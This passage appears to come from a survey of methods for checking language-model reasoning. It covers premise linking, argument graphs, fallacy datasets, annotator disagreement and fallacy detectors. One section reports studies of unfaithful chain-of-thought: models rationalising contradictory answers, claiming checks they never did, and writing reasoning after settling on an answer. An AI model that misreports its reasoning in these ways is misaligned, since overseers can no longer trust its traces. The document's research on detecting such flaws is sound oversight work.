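The PARC figures come from a public rebuttal by its developers, because Fang and colleagues did not have the code to run it. Still, most of the gain over checking everything at once appeared without any premise links. Links were useful in an artificial puzzle, where they were known from the program that generated it. Each number in the puzzle is the sum of two numbers in the row above. On the largest puzzles, with 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98 out of 100 when it checked one addition at a time, and about 50 when it checked them all together. Showing a checker only the premises seems to work better when the links are certain than when a model has to guess them from prose.

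### Graphs of longer traces

PARC's solutions averaged only about seven steps. The traces that Lee and colleagues studied are much longer, and their graphs have to represent reversals in the reasoning. Four of the researchers annotated 31 traces in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with two people on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for step labels and 0.92 for links. In the essay and debate corpora, by contrast, links seem to be harder to annotate than components. One reason for the difference may be that links in a calculation are often easy to see because a number or formula reappears. The annotators also started from the same segmentation, so they couldn't disagree about where steps began.

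Software did less well. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at finding links, had an F1 of 0.65 against the human graphs, where a link counted as correct only if its label was also right. When the researchers instead corrected 30 automatic graphs by hand, the score was 0.87, but people who edit a draft are likely to leave some of its mistakes.

Lee and colleagues then used software to annotate 1,260 traces. In those from reasoning models, 79.6% of false steps had no connection to the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. In the hall example, the model might write after step 3, "Wait, 80% of 180 is 144", and redo the sum. The false step would still be in the text, but the final answer would not depend on it. A judge who rejected every trace with a false step would therefore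 reject many good answers. The 79.6% may be too high, however, because an error can look unused when the software misses a link.

Tracing an error through the links also requires knowing how premises combine. PARC's search marks a step as unsupported if any of its premises is false. This is right for step 5, which needs the takings from both nights, but wrong if a model reaches the same result by two independent methods and only one of them fails. The graphs of Pirozelli and colleagues distinguish premises that work only together from premises that each support the conclusion alone. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes most traces as a line with occasional branches, and reports that points where several lines of work join are relatively rare. But the final answer often depends on those joins.

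Pirozelli and colleagues also want to connect ordinary text to argumentation frameworks, formal systems that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework treats arguments as points and attacks as arrows, and works out which arguments can stand together. An attacked argument can recover if another argument defeats its attacker. This seems a natural way to handle self-correction, but the rules consider only the attacks and don't check the arithmetic. "80% of 180 is 144" attacks step 2 and defeats it. If the model then writes, "No, I was right the first time," that attacks the correction. If nothing answers this second attack, the framework restores 134, even though 144 is correct.

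Pirozelli and colleagues also did not test their system on reasoning traces. The system first identifies one main conclusion and then works backwards from it. This suits a textbook argument of a few sentences, but a long trace may contain several answers before the final one.

### What a correct graph leaves out

The links in the hall example would be the same if step 2 had given the right figure, 144. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how well structure alone predicts whether a final answer is right. They turned traces on graduate-level science questions into graphs, removed the text, and trained neural networks on what remained. The networks' predictions were correct 65% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the traces. A baseline that used only length was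 correct 58% to 66% of the time.

The networks detected about two-thirds of the redundant steps but only 8% of the steps that contained an outright error, such as a wrong computation or an unsupported claim. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy is visible in the graph because it depends on how a step relates to its neighbours, while most errors lie inside a step. Wrong answers were associated with steps that merge many lines of work, so a judge might use the graph to decide which steps to read first, but would still have to read them to find the errors.

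Current models are good at linking reasoning steps when given the steps. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) used questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They first gave models the intermediate questions and answers and asked only for the links. Then they withheld the answers, and finally the intermediate questions too.

| Model | Links, everything given (F1) | Intermediate answers (F1) | Links recovered, nothing broken down |
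|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 89% |

Answers are scored by counting overlapping words, so right answers in different wording lose marks. This may partly explain GPT-5's low score. Newer models would probably do better throughout. Even so, GPT-5 linked the steps much better than Llama but scored lower on the answers, so how well a model links steps is a poor guide to whether the content of its graph is right.

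Unstated premises are harder still, because a program cannot extract text that isn't there. The earlier claim that f has a maximum because it is continuous on an open interval rests on a false principle that the text never states. PARC's instructions for labelling premises put general mathematical principles into a "step 0" together with the problem statement. The graph would therefore link the claim to step 0 without a separate node for the false principle, and only a judge who knew the theorem would catch the mistake.

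Software can try to supply the missing premise. Pirozelli and colleagues built a system that does this, and two annotators rated its premises 2.86 out of 3 on average, but the arguments were short textbook ones on everyday and philosophical topics. In the continuity example, a model might supply the correct theorem, including the closed interval it requires, and a hurried reader might not notice that the theorem doesn't apply. Some systems check truth separately. Chen and colleagues, for instance, find premises with PARC's method, then look up factual claims on the web and pass logical steps to a solver.

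### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful traces by asking models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. They did not plant hints or edit the model's text.

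Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, saying that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it often answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons led the model to answer no.

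The study used 4,834 pairs of questions and ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole type of question, and the errors went in the same direction.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
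| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The problem was common in some models and almost absent in others, at least on short factual questions. None of these models is current. The low figures don't show that the other traces were faithful, because a model can be consistent and still leave out its real reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that different wordings might simply lead a model to recall different facts. That would not explain the unfaithful pairs, a median of 18%, in which a model cited the same facts both times but argued differently.

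They found another kind of unfaithfulness in solutions to hard mathematics problems. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one example for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its answer, n = 1, was correct, but the same model judged the step invalid in a separate conversation. Premise linking could help here, because the only visible support for a claim about infinitely many cases is one failed example.

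In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that the internal layers of nine open models gave to the correct answer, to estimate when each model had settled on its answer. They compared this with whether the model had stated the answer in its text yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had already levelled off while the model kept writing out reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy. The comparison measures timing, so it doesn't show that the extra steps were false. A model that reaches an answer early and then honestly writes out a proof would also produce mismatches.

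The links between steps in the text may not match the links in the model's computation either. Lee and colleagues compared their annotated graphs with the results of an earlier method, which blocks a model's access to one step and measures how much a later step changes. This method predicted the annotated links little better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it.

Faithfulness matters less when a judge only wants to know whether the reasoning is correct. A proof with no false steps is correct even if the model guessed the answer first. In the reversed questions, at least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so there is a flaw for a checker to find. Faithfulness matters more when a judge uses the trace to predict what the model will do next or to find out why it made a choice. For that purpose, Arcuschin and colleagues consider written reasoning more useful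 as grounds for distrusting an answer than for certifying one.

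## How fallacy datasets are labelled, and why annotators disagree

Fallacy detection aims to separate good reasons from bad ones, which argument mining cannot do. Researchers train and test fallacy detectors on texts that people have labelled, usually with the name of a fallacy or with "no fallacy". These annotators often disagree, sometimes about whether the argument is flawed at all.

### Where the examples come from

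Some dataset builders collect ready-made examples. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (2022) introduced LOGIC, a set of short examples mostly from quiz websites, and LOGIC-Climate, a set of passages from climate news. Neither contains sound arguments, so *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) had to take "valid" sentences from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, to test its detector. A detector could do well on such a mixture by recognising which dataset a sentence came from.

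Other researchers collect fallacies from real discussions. *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions* (Sahai, Balalau and Horincar, 2021) searched Reddit for replies that mentioned a fallacy by name, then asked crowd workers whether the comment being replied to really contained it. Two workers judged each comment and an expert broke ties. They found the named fallacy in only 1,708 of the 3,358 comments, although the researchers had already dropped the fallacies that Reddit users tended to misunderstand. Like Boudry's students, Reddit users often saw a fallacy where there wasn't one. The workers checked each comment for one fallacy only, so a comment labelled "no fallacy" may still contain a different one.

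A third approach is to have people write fallacies on purpose. *Argotario* (Habernal et al., 2017) is a game in which players try to fool each other with fallacious arguments. The writer's intended fallacy type counts as one vote, at least four other players guess the type, and software estimates the label from all the votes. For *CoCoLoFA*, Yeh et al. (2024) paid 143 crowd workers to write comments on news articles, with suggestions from GPT-4. They told each worker which fallacy to commit, or to commit none, and used that instruction as the label.

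The other datasets in the table label or relabel existing text. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) describes Faina, a dataset of Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. For MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues discarded the labels on 200 texts from earlier datasets and labelled the texts again. *Touché26-Fallacy-Detection* (2026) rewrites comments from the Reddit corpus so that they make sense outside their threads.

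| Dataset | Text | Fallacy types | Size | Source of labels | Agreement | Items with no fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | Arguments written in a game | 5 | 1,338 | Players' votes | – | 429 |
| Reddit corpus | Reddit comments | 8 | 3,358 | Two crowd workers, plus an expert for ties | Kappa 0.38 to 0.64, by type | 1,650 |
| LOGIC | Mostly quiz sites | 13 | 2,449 | Reconciled to one label | – | None |
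| LOGIC-Climate | Climate news | 13 | 1,079 | Reconciled to one label | – | None |
| US presidential debates | Transcripts, 1960 to 2016 | 6, or 14 with subtypes | 1,628 | Reconciled to one label | Alpha 0.46 to 0.60 | None |
| MAFALDA | Reddit, LOGIC, climate and debate texts | 23 | 200 texts | Five researchers, by discussion | – | 63 |
| CoCoLoFa | News comments written to order | 8 | 7,706 | The writer's instructions | Kappa 0.47 between two experts | 3,130 |
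| Faina | Italian tweets | 20 | 11,064 passages in 1,440 posts | Two experts | Gamma 0.62 for passages, 0.54 for types | None |
| Touché 2026 | Reddit corpus, rewritten | As in the Reddit corpus | – | Based on the Reddit corpus | – | Yes, chosen to resemble fallacies |

The Touché set is unusual because its sound arguments were chosen for resembling particular fallacies. It also includes an "enhanced" version of each text, which a person or program that knew the label rewrote to make the pattern of reasoning more explicit. A detector tested on that version gets help it would not have with new text.

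The number of types in a dataset is a poor guide to how finely it distinguishes fallacies. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) points out that LOGIC's "intentional fallacy" class includes moving the goalposts, shifting the burden of proof and the "no true Scotsman" move, which look very different in text. Faina's types include loaded language and slogans, which Helwe and colleagues leave out because a slogan isn't an argument. Four of Faina's 20 types (loaded language, appeal to emotion, vagueness and name calling) make up 63% of its labelled passages. The average passage labelled as loaded language is two or three words long, so much of the dataset concerns word choice more than inference.

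### Which agreement figures are comparable

The table mixes kappa, alpha and gamma, which is for annotators who mark passages of varying length that may overlap. Scores on different statistics aren't directly comparable, so Faina's 0.62 doesn't mean that its annotators agreed more than the Reddit workers did.

Agreement scores also depend on when researchers measure them. Faina's figures come after five rounds in which the two annotators discussed their differences and corrected mistakes. Helwe and colleagues report that in an earlier dataset of propaganda in news articles, gamma rose from 0.26 to 0.60 once the annotators had reconciled their labels. The lower figure is a better guide to how closely two people would agree when labelling independently.

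*Before Name-calling* (2018) reports a kappa of 0.79, higher than any in the table. That figure covers only personal attacks, and it compares the pooled answers of two groups of six crowd workers, which hides much of the disagreement between individuals. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) reports a kappa of 0.47 on a harder task, in which two annotators labelled passages from climate articles using ten fallacy types. Those annotators could read climate scientists' comments on each passage, so lack of subject knowledge can't fully explain their disagreement.

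The Reddit corpus and CoCoLoFa use the same eight fallacies, so comparing them is fairest. Yeh and colleagues hired two experts with doctorates in linguistics to label 237 CoCoLoFa comments and a sample of the Reddit corpus. All the figures below are Cohen's kappa, measuring agreement on whether a given label applies.

| Label | Reddit corpus, crowd workers | Reddit corpus, two experts | CoCoLoFa, two experts |
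|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Appeal to majority | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Appeal to nature | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Appeal to tradition | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Appeal to worse problems | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| False dilemma | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Hasty generalisation | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Slippery slope | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| No fallacy | – | 0.14 | 0.28 |

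On the Reddit comments, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did. The crowd workers' task was easier, because they only had to decide whether one named fallacy was present, while the experts had to consider the whole list. The two groups' samples also differed.

Hasty generalisation and false dilemma are at or near the bottom of every column, probably because the text doesn't settle whether either label applies, whereas an appeal to tradition usually mentions a tradition. A reader must decide how much evidence would have been enough before calling a generalisation hasty, and must think of a third option before calling a dilemma false.

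The experts rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 on both datasets and seldom wanted more context. An overseer who consulted only one of them would have had little warning that the other might disagree.

### Why readers disagree

Some disagreements arise because the definitions of fallacies overlap. In one of Helwe and colleagues' examples, the argument is that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. This could be false causality, if the two results are unrelated. It could also be causal oversimplification, since a past winner is better known, which probably helps, but other factors matter too. Annotators can therefore agree that the argument is bad and still defend different labels.

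Datasets also define the same fallacy differently. MAFALDA defines an appeal to authority as relying on someone whose expertise is missing or doubtful. CoCoLoFa's definition also covers valid experts if the arguer offers no other evidence, and its example is an appeal to Richard Dawkins on evolution. Annotators who followed their instructions perfectly would still disagree about the appeal to the climatologist, because it would be a fallacy under CoCoLoFa's definition but not an appeal to authority under MAFALDA's.

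Annotators also disagree about unstated premises. "Are you for America? Vote for me!" contains no explicit argument that there are only two options. One reader adds "or else you are against America" and sees a false dilemma, while another sees an ordinary slogan. They disagree about what the argument is, so better definitions of the fallacies would not settle the dispute.

Readers also have different background knowledge. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" This is a reasonable warning to someone who thinks that people catch the virus from contaminated surfaces, but an appeal to fear to someone who thinks they don't. A judge couldn't decide between these readings from the wording alone and would have to look up how the virus spreads.

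Annotators who agree on the facts and on what a comment means can still set different thresholds for calling it a fallacy. A CoCoLoFa comment about abortion law argued that "the majority's voice should be the guiding light for lawmakers" because that is what democracy means. Both experts noticed the appeal to the majority, but only one called it a fallacy, while the other thought it was a legitimate way to explain what democracy is. Yeh and colleagues found that one of their experts consistently saw more fallacies than the other.

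In datasets written to order, readers may also find a different fallacy from the one the writer intended, or none. The two experts' agreement with CoCoLoFa's assigned labels averaged 0.57 and 0.46. They judged 12 of the 237 comments to be valid arguments that only resembled a fallacy. Voting in Argotario can override the writer's intended label when the text doesn't fit it, but CoCoLoFa keeps the assigned label. Yeh and colleagues ask whether the writer, the reader or somebody else should decide. The writer's intent hardly matters for checking a model's reasoning, because a bad inference doesn't support its conclusion whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

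### One right answer, several, or two test sets

Dataset builders usually resolve disagreements between annotators through discussion, a vote or an expert's decision. Alhindi and colleagues had an expert in argumentation review every label, including those on which the annotators agreed. Reconciling labels catches careless mistakes and gives each item a single answer that is easy to score against. But a detector then loses marks for calling the New Hampshire argument false causality if the annotators happened to settle on causal oversimplification.

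Labelling takes less work when annotators are asked for less detail. The four annotators for *SLURG* (2025) used only MAFALDA's three broad categories (fallacies of logic, emotion and credibility) because they expected the full list of 23 to be too difficult and slow to apply.

Helwe and colleagues keep the full list of fallacies but accept more than one label for a passage. Five researchers discussed each suspect passage and recorded alternative labels where they could defend more than one. "No fallacy" can be one of the alternatives, which makes flagging the passage optional. Labelling 200 texts this way took 130 person-hours.

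Their scoring rule compares each passage that a detector marks with each passage in the answer key. If the detector's label isn't among the acceptable ones, the match is worth 0. Otherwise it is worth the length of the overlap divided by the length of one of the passages:

- For precision, divide by the length of the detector's passage, take the best match for each passage the detector marked, and average.
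- For recall, divide by the length of the answer key's passage, take the best match for each passage in the key, and average. Leave out the optional passages.

Suppose a text contains these three passages, and the detector marks the first and third in full:

| Passage | Acceptable labels | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|
| He won the last primary, so he will win the next one. | False causality; causal oversimplification | Causal oversimplification |
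| Are you for America? Vote for me! | False dilemma; no fallacy | – |
| He is a crook, so his tax plan won't work. | Ad hominem | Slippery slope |

One of the detector's two labels is acceptable, so precision is 0.5. Recall is also 0.5, because the detector got one of the two required passages right. The second passage is optional, so leaving it unlabelled doesn't lower recall. F1 is therefore 0.5. If the detector had also labelled the second passage a false dilemma, precision would have risen to 0.67 with no change in recall. If it had marked only half of the first passage, recall would have fallen to 0.25. With a conventional answer key that accepted only "false causality" for the first passage, the detector would have scored zero.

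In the third passage, the detector correctly flagged the argument as fallacious but named the wrong type, so scoring by exact type gives it no more credit than if it had flagged a sentence with no fallacy. Helwe and colleagues also score the simpler question of whether a passage is fallacious at all, and on that question this detector would score 1.0.

Ramponi and colleagues argue for keeping annotators' labels separate. Their two annotators worked alone, then discussed each difference. They corrected mistakes and lapses of attention, but kept their original labels where both readings were plausible or they still disagreed. This took about 380 person-hours. The researchers treat the two resulting versions of the test set as equally valid and average a detector's scores on them.

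Scoring a detector against each annotator's version and averaging the results preserves information that a vote would destroy, but no detector can get a perfect score when the annotators disagree. Suppose each annotator marks ten passages and they have five in common. A detector that copies one annotator exactly scores 1.0 on that version and 0.5 on the other, for an average of 0.75. A detector that flags all 15 passages scores 0.8 on both, which is the highest possible average. A detector therefore does best by flagging whatever either annotator would flag. MAFALDA's rule is more neutral because it allows a detector to flag disputed passages or leave them alone.

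The choice between these schemes depends partly on whether disagreement is random. If it is, a vote among more annotators should bring the labels closer to the truth. In a case study of a different labelling task, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual annotators, and from pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed. The difference between the CoCoLoFa experts looks similar. A vote among strict and lenient annotators produces moderately strict labels, which aren't necessarily more accurate.

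Keeping every answer means keeping some that are wrong. In both MAFALDA and Faina, a small group decided which disagreements were legitimate, and another group might have decided differently. Yeh and colleagues recommend asking annotators to give a reason for each label, though they expect this to be expensive. The reasons would let an outsider see whether two labels differ because of different readings or because of a mistake.

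### Four people and twenty texts

Helwe and colleagues also tested how well people do on MAFALDA. Four volunteers who had not worked on the answer key labelled 20 of the texts, and some took up to four hours. The table shows their average F1 and the score of a program guessing at random on the same texts.

| Question | People | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the passage fallacious? | 0.749 | 0.211 |
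| Is it a fallacy of emotion, logic or credibility? | 0.352 | 0.013 |
| Which of the 23 types is it? | 0.186 | 0.004 |

The volunteers often found the right passages but rarely named the fallacy correctly. Their labelling habits also differed a great deal. One volunteer marked seven slippery slopes and five cases of equivocation, while the answer key had one of each. In one text, the writer argued that reasonable gun regulations don't lead to the government keeping lists and eventually coming for every gun owner. The answer key has no fallacy for this text, but all four volunteers gave it a fallacy label, each a different one.

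When Helwe and colleagues used each volunteer's labels in turn as the answer key for the other three, the highest average score for exact fallacy types was 0.144. The average score against their own key was 0.186, and they conclude that their key is better than any individual's. But their key allows several answers for some passages and treats other passages as optional, which makes it easier to match. The difference is also small for a sample of 20 texts.

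The 0.186 figure comes from volunteers who worked or studied in statistics, data science and computing, so it does not show what experts could do. The volunteers' native languages were French and Arabic, while the texts were in English. The five researchers who wrote the answer key were computer scientists, and none of them was a native English speaker either. People trained in argumentation might do much better, although the CoCoLoFa experts' results suggest that training would not remove the problem.

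### The name of the flaw or its existence

A judge who has to accept or reject a piece of reasoning can often manage without the name of the flaw. If annotators disagreed only about names, their disagreement would matter little for oversight. The MAFALDA study seems to support this hopeful view, since its scores drop so sharply between the first question and the last. The answer key does too, in a modest way. It has 65 passages with more than one acceptable label, and "no fallacy" is an option for only 14. (The paper gives conflicting totals for the number of passages, so it is unclear what share these are.)

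In CoCoLoFa, by contrast, the two experts disagreed mostly about whether a comment was fallacious. When both saw a fallacy, they usually agreed on the type. The bottom row of the kappa table gives agreement on whether a comment is fallacious, which was 0.28 on CoCoLoFa and 0.14 on the Reddit sample. The Reddit figure may be artificially low, because only one in nine of the sampled comments was labelled free of fallacy in the corpus, and kappa tends to fall when one label dominates. That doesn't explain the low figure for CoCoLoFa, where about two in five comments have the "no fallacy" label. Faina's annotators also had more trouble agreeing on which passages to mark than on which fallacy to label them as.

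The number of fallacy types explains part of the conflict. CoCoLoFa has eight types that are fairly easy to tell apart, so readers can easily name a fallacy once they have decided that something is wrong. MAFALDA has 23, several of them similar to each other. Faina has nearly as many, but its annotators had five rounds of discussion to learn the distinctions. The studies also measure agreement differently. The MAFALDA study gives partial credit for overlapping passages and doesn't correct for chance, so its score of 0.749 may overstate agreement. On balance, the disagreement about whether a fallacy is present seems real and substantial, and a longer list of types adds disagreement about which type it is.

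Disagreement between annotators makes it hard to say what the best possible score for a detector would be. A program can score above the human average by learning the habits of the people who made the labels. Yeh and colleagues' best detector, for example, reached an F1 of 0.86 on whether CoCoLoFa comments were fallacious. Its precision and recall correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 with the labels, while the two experts, both linguists, reached 0.40 and 0.23 on a different sample. The detector may have learned how crowd workers write when asked to produce a particular fallacy, such as a slippery slope, and it is probably not a better judge of arguments than the experts.

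A detector trained on one person's labels learns that person's strictness. An overseer using a detector trained on the stricter CoCoLoFa expert's labels would get more flags, and the more lenient expert would call many of them false alarms. Scoring the detector against either expert's labels can't show which expert is right.

Annotators may never agree on whether a remark about democracy is a fallacy, but calculation or proof can settle the label for technical errors in a model's reasoning, such as the claim that 80% of 180 is 134 when it is 144. Low agreement about informal fallacies therefore doesn't set a comparable limit on how well a checker could find technical errors.

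## How fallacy detectors work and what they score

A fallacy detector can decide whether an argument is fallacious, name the type of fallacy, or both. Many published scores measure only how well detectors name the type, because datasets such as LOGIC contain no sound arguments.

Detectors seem to be worse at recognizing that a comment contains a fallacy than at identifying which fallacy it is, and a judge mostly needs the first skill. Singh and colleagues trained an encoder on CoCoLoFa to label each comment with one of eight fallacies or "no fallacy". Of the fallacious comments it got wrong, it labelled 77% "no fallacy" and 23% as a different fallacy. "No fallacy" is the largest class, so it would be a common wrong answer anyway, but the pattern held up in a statistical test that allowed for how often the detector gave that label.

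Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public competition on Reddit comments, scored detecting fallacious arguments separately from naming the type of fallacy. In the official results, the best detection system had a macro-F1 of 0.807. The best naming system scored 0.859, even though it had eight types to choose from. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on detection and 0.13 on naming. But the organisers scored naming only on fallacious arguments, so those systems did not have to distinguish them from non-fallacious ones.

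### Five kinds of detector

The oldest current method is to fine-tune an encoder, as in argument mining. The encoder takes a text and outputs a probability for each label. To mark passages instead of whole texts, it labels each word as the beginning of a fallacy, inside one, or outside one. Encoders need little compute to run, but fine-tuning them usually takes a thousand or more labelled examples, and their output includes no reasons for the labels.

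In zero-shot prompting, a language model receives a text and a list of fallacy names, sometimes with definitions, and picks a name without being given labelled examples. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared such single prompts with conversations of two or three rounds. In one scheme, the model extracted the premises and conclusion, judged whether the premises entailed the conclusion, and then named the fallacy. This scheme, which in effect adds a small argument-mining step before fallacy detection, ranked last of the seven on average. The best scheme had the model summarise, paraphrase or draw inferences from the text before analysing it.

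The poor result for premise extraction doesn't settle whether argument mining can help, because the models are old and many good arguments would fail a test of strict entailment. Extra rounds also helped the strongest model less. On Reddit comments, they raised the macro-F1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 0.68 to 0.77, but GPT-4's only from 0.79 to 0.81. These figures are for whichever scheme did best on the test data, so they are slightly inflated.

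A third method replaces definitions with yes-or-no questions. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) had language models turn the descriptions of 232 fallacies into such questions, then checked the questions by hand and added the answers that each fallacy requires. The detector works through the questions and returns the first fallacy whose required answers all match. For an appeal to unqualified authority, the questions might be "Does the argument rely on what some person says?" (yes) and "Is that person an expert in the field?" (no). The second question is again one of Walton's critical questions, and the model still needs information about the person's expertise to answer it.

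In a further version, the model also uses a graph of fallacies that are easily confused, such as quoting someone out of context and changing a sentence's meaning by stressing a different word. It goes through the questions for the related fallacies before choosing an answer. Wang and colleagues tested each version on 232 statements, one for each fallacy. The table shows how often each model identified the right fallacy.

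| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of all 232 fallacies | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Choose a broad category first, then narrow down | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions and graph | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The questions alone helped only one of the three models. All three did best with the graph, but Wang and colleagues built it from the mistakes models had made on the same 232 statements, so it contained hints about the test. The gain would probably be smaller on new statements.

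It is also doubtful that the models followed the steps. By Claude Sonnet 4's own description, it often matched patterns by intuition first, although such self-descriptions are weak evidence. When the researchers split the task into separate queries for 27 of the statements, accuracy rose from about 55% to 67%, but this took two days because of rate limits. An overseer who wants a checklist followed may have to run each question separately and accept the extra time or expense.

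The fourth method, described in *Beyond Logical Forms*, has a language model work out the patterns from examples. First, a Llama model explains why each training example in LOGIC commits its labelled fallacy. For each fallacy, OpenAI's o4-mini then reads all the examples and explanations and writes a few general patterns, replacing the subject matter with placeholders but keeping words and phrases that signal the fallacy. One pattern is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." Finally, the detector receives the patterns in its prompt and picks the fallacy that fits.

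On LOGIC's 13 fallacy types, adding patterns to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 73.5%. Adding standard logical forms from a website about fallacies raised it only to 65.4%. The best result, 74.2%, came from o4-mini when its prompt also included similar examples with explanations. These scores measure only how often the models named the right type of fallacy. The models did better on fallacies with a recognisable structure, such as circular reasoning, than on ones that depend more on meaning, such as equivocation.

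Some of the model's errors were close to the right answer. In one example, a doctor defends using the drug somatostatin for acute pancreatitis by saying that the department has done so for years and is satisfied with the results. The dataset labels this an irrelevant authority. The model ranked appeal to popularity first and the dataset's label second. When the model could offer five patterns, they included the right type 88.5% of the time. But a judge couldn't learn from either label whether somatostatin works for pancreatitis, which would be the important question if a model had written the argument.

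The fifth method is modelled on a trial. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes CourtEval, a system for grading text in which one model acts as judge, a second as prosecutor and a third as defence lawyer. If it were used to detect fallacies, the prosecutor would argue that the text contains one, the defence lawyer would argue that it doesn't, and the judge's verdict would be the label.

The courtroom system llm-court-01 won on Touché's original text, but a courtroom system from the organisers scored 0.704, below a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder at 0.737. Without a test of the same model with and without the courtroom format, it is unclear how much the format contributed. The winning team's courtroom systems did less well at naming the type of fallacy. The better of the two gave no valid type for 25 of the 115 fallacious arguments, perhaps because it had judged them sound. It named the correct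 type for 71 of the other 90.

### How rewriting gave away the answers at Touché

The Touché scores so far are for the original text, which the organisers call the "base" version. According to the task page, the "enhanced" version was written with knowledge of the correct labels.

The page gives an example labelled hasty generalisation. In the base version, the writer complains that a friend's Honda Civic died at 80,000 miles and that the transmission in the writer's own Honda failed twice, and concludes that the whole brand is overrated. The enhanced version makes the argument worse by exaggerating this fallacy. It adds "That's all the proof anyone needs" and claims that every Honda ever made is the same.

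This is label leakage, where information about the right answer gets into the input. If many rewritten hasty generalisations contain phrases like "all the proof anyone needs", a detector can learn to recognise those phrases without learning to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The scores below are macro-F1 for deciding whether an argument is fallacious.

| System | Base text | Enhanced text |
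|---|---|---|
| Best entry on each version | 0.807 | 0.957 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 0.737 | 0.927 |
| Organisers' courtroom system | 0.704 | 0.841 |
| Word-count classifier | – | 0.884 |
| Organisers' simple language-model baseline | 0.460 | 0.438 |

The word-count classifier weights each word by how often it appears in the text and how rare it is elsewhere, then adds up the evidence for each label. It ignores word order almost entirely, so it can't follow an argument from premise to conclusion. Yet it scored 0.884 on the enhanced text, well above the best system on the base text, and 0.954 at naming the fallacy type. No team entered a word-count classifier on the base text, so we don't know how much the rewriting helped it, but RoBERTa gained 19 points from the rewriting.

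Part of that gain may have come from clearer arguments, which should be easier to judge. If greater clarity were the rewriting's only effect, a detector that had never seen Touché's rewrites should also have raised fewer false alarms on them. Singh and colleagues tested such a detector, trained on CoCoLoFa, and it wrongly flagged 26% of the competition's sound arguments in the base version and 37% in the enhanced version. RoBERTa's false alarms fell from about 19% to 7% after it had trained on enhanced examples, probably because it had learned how the rewriter treated each label.

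The base score of 0.807 therefore matters most. Going by the recall figures, the winner caught 90 of 115 fallacies and wrongly flagged 20 of 118 sound arguments. With so few arguments, chance could move the score by about 0.05 either way.

### Why the scores depend on the kind of text

Pan and colleagues tested the same methods on seven datasets, so their comparison is useful despite its age. The table gives macro-F1 scores for identifying the type of fallacy. In the Argotario and COVID-19 datasets, "no fallacy" was also a possible answer.

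| Text | Fallacy types | T5, fine-tuned on that dataset | GPT-4, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Argotario, written in a game | 5 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LOGIC, mostly quiz sites | 13 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| US presidential debates | 5 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Propaganda in news articles | 13 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| MAFALDA, mixed sources | 23 | – | 0.49 |
| COVID-19 news and posts | 9 | – | 0.20 |

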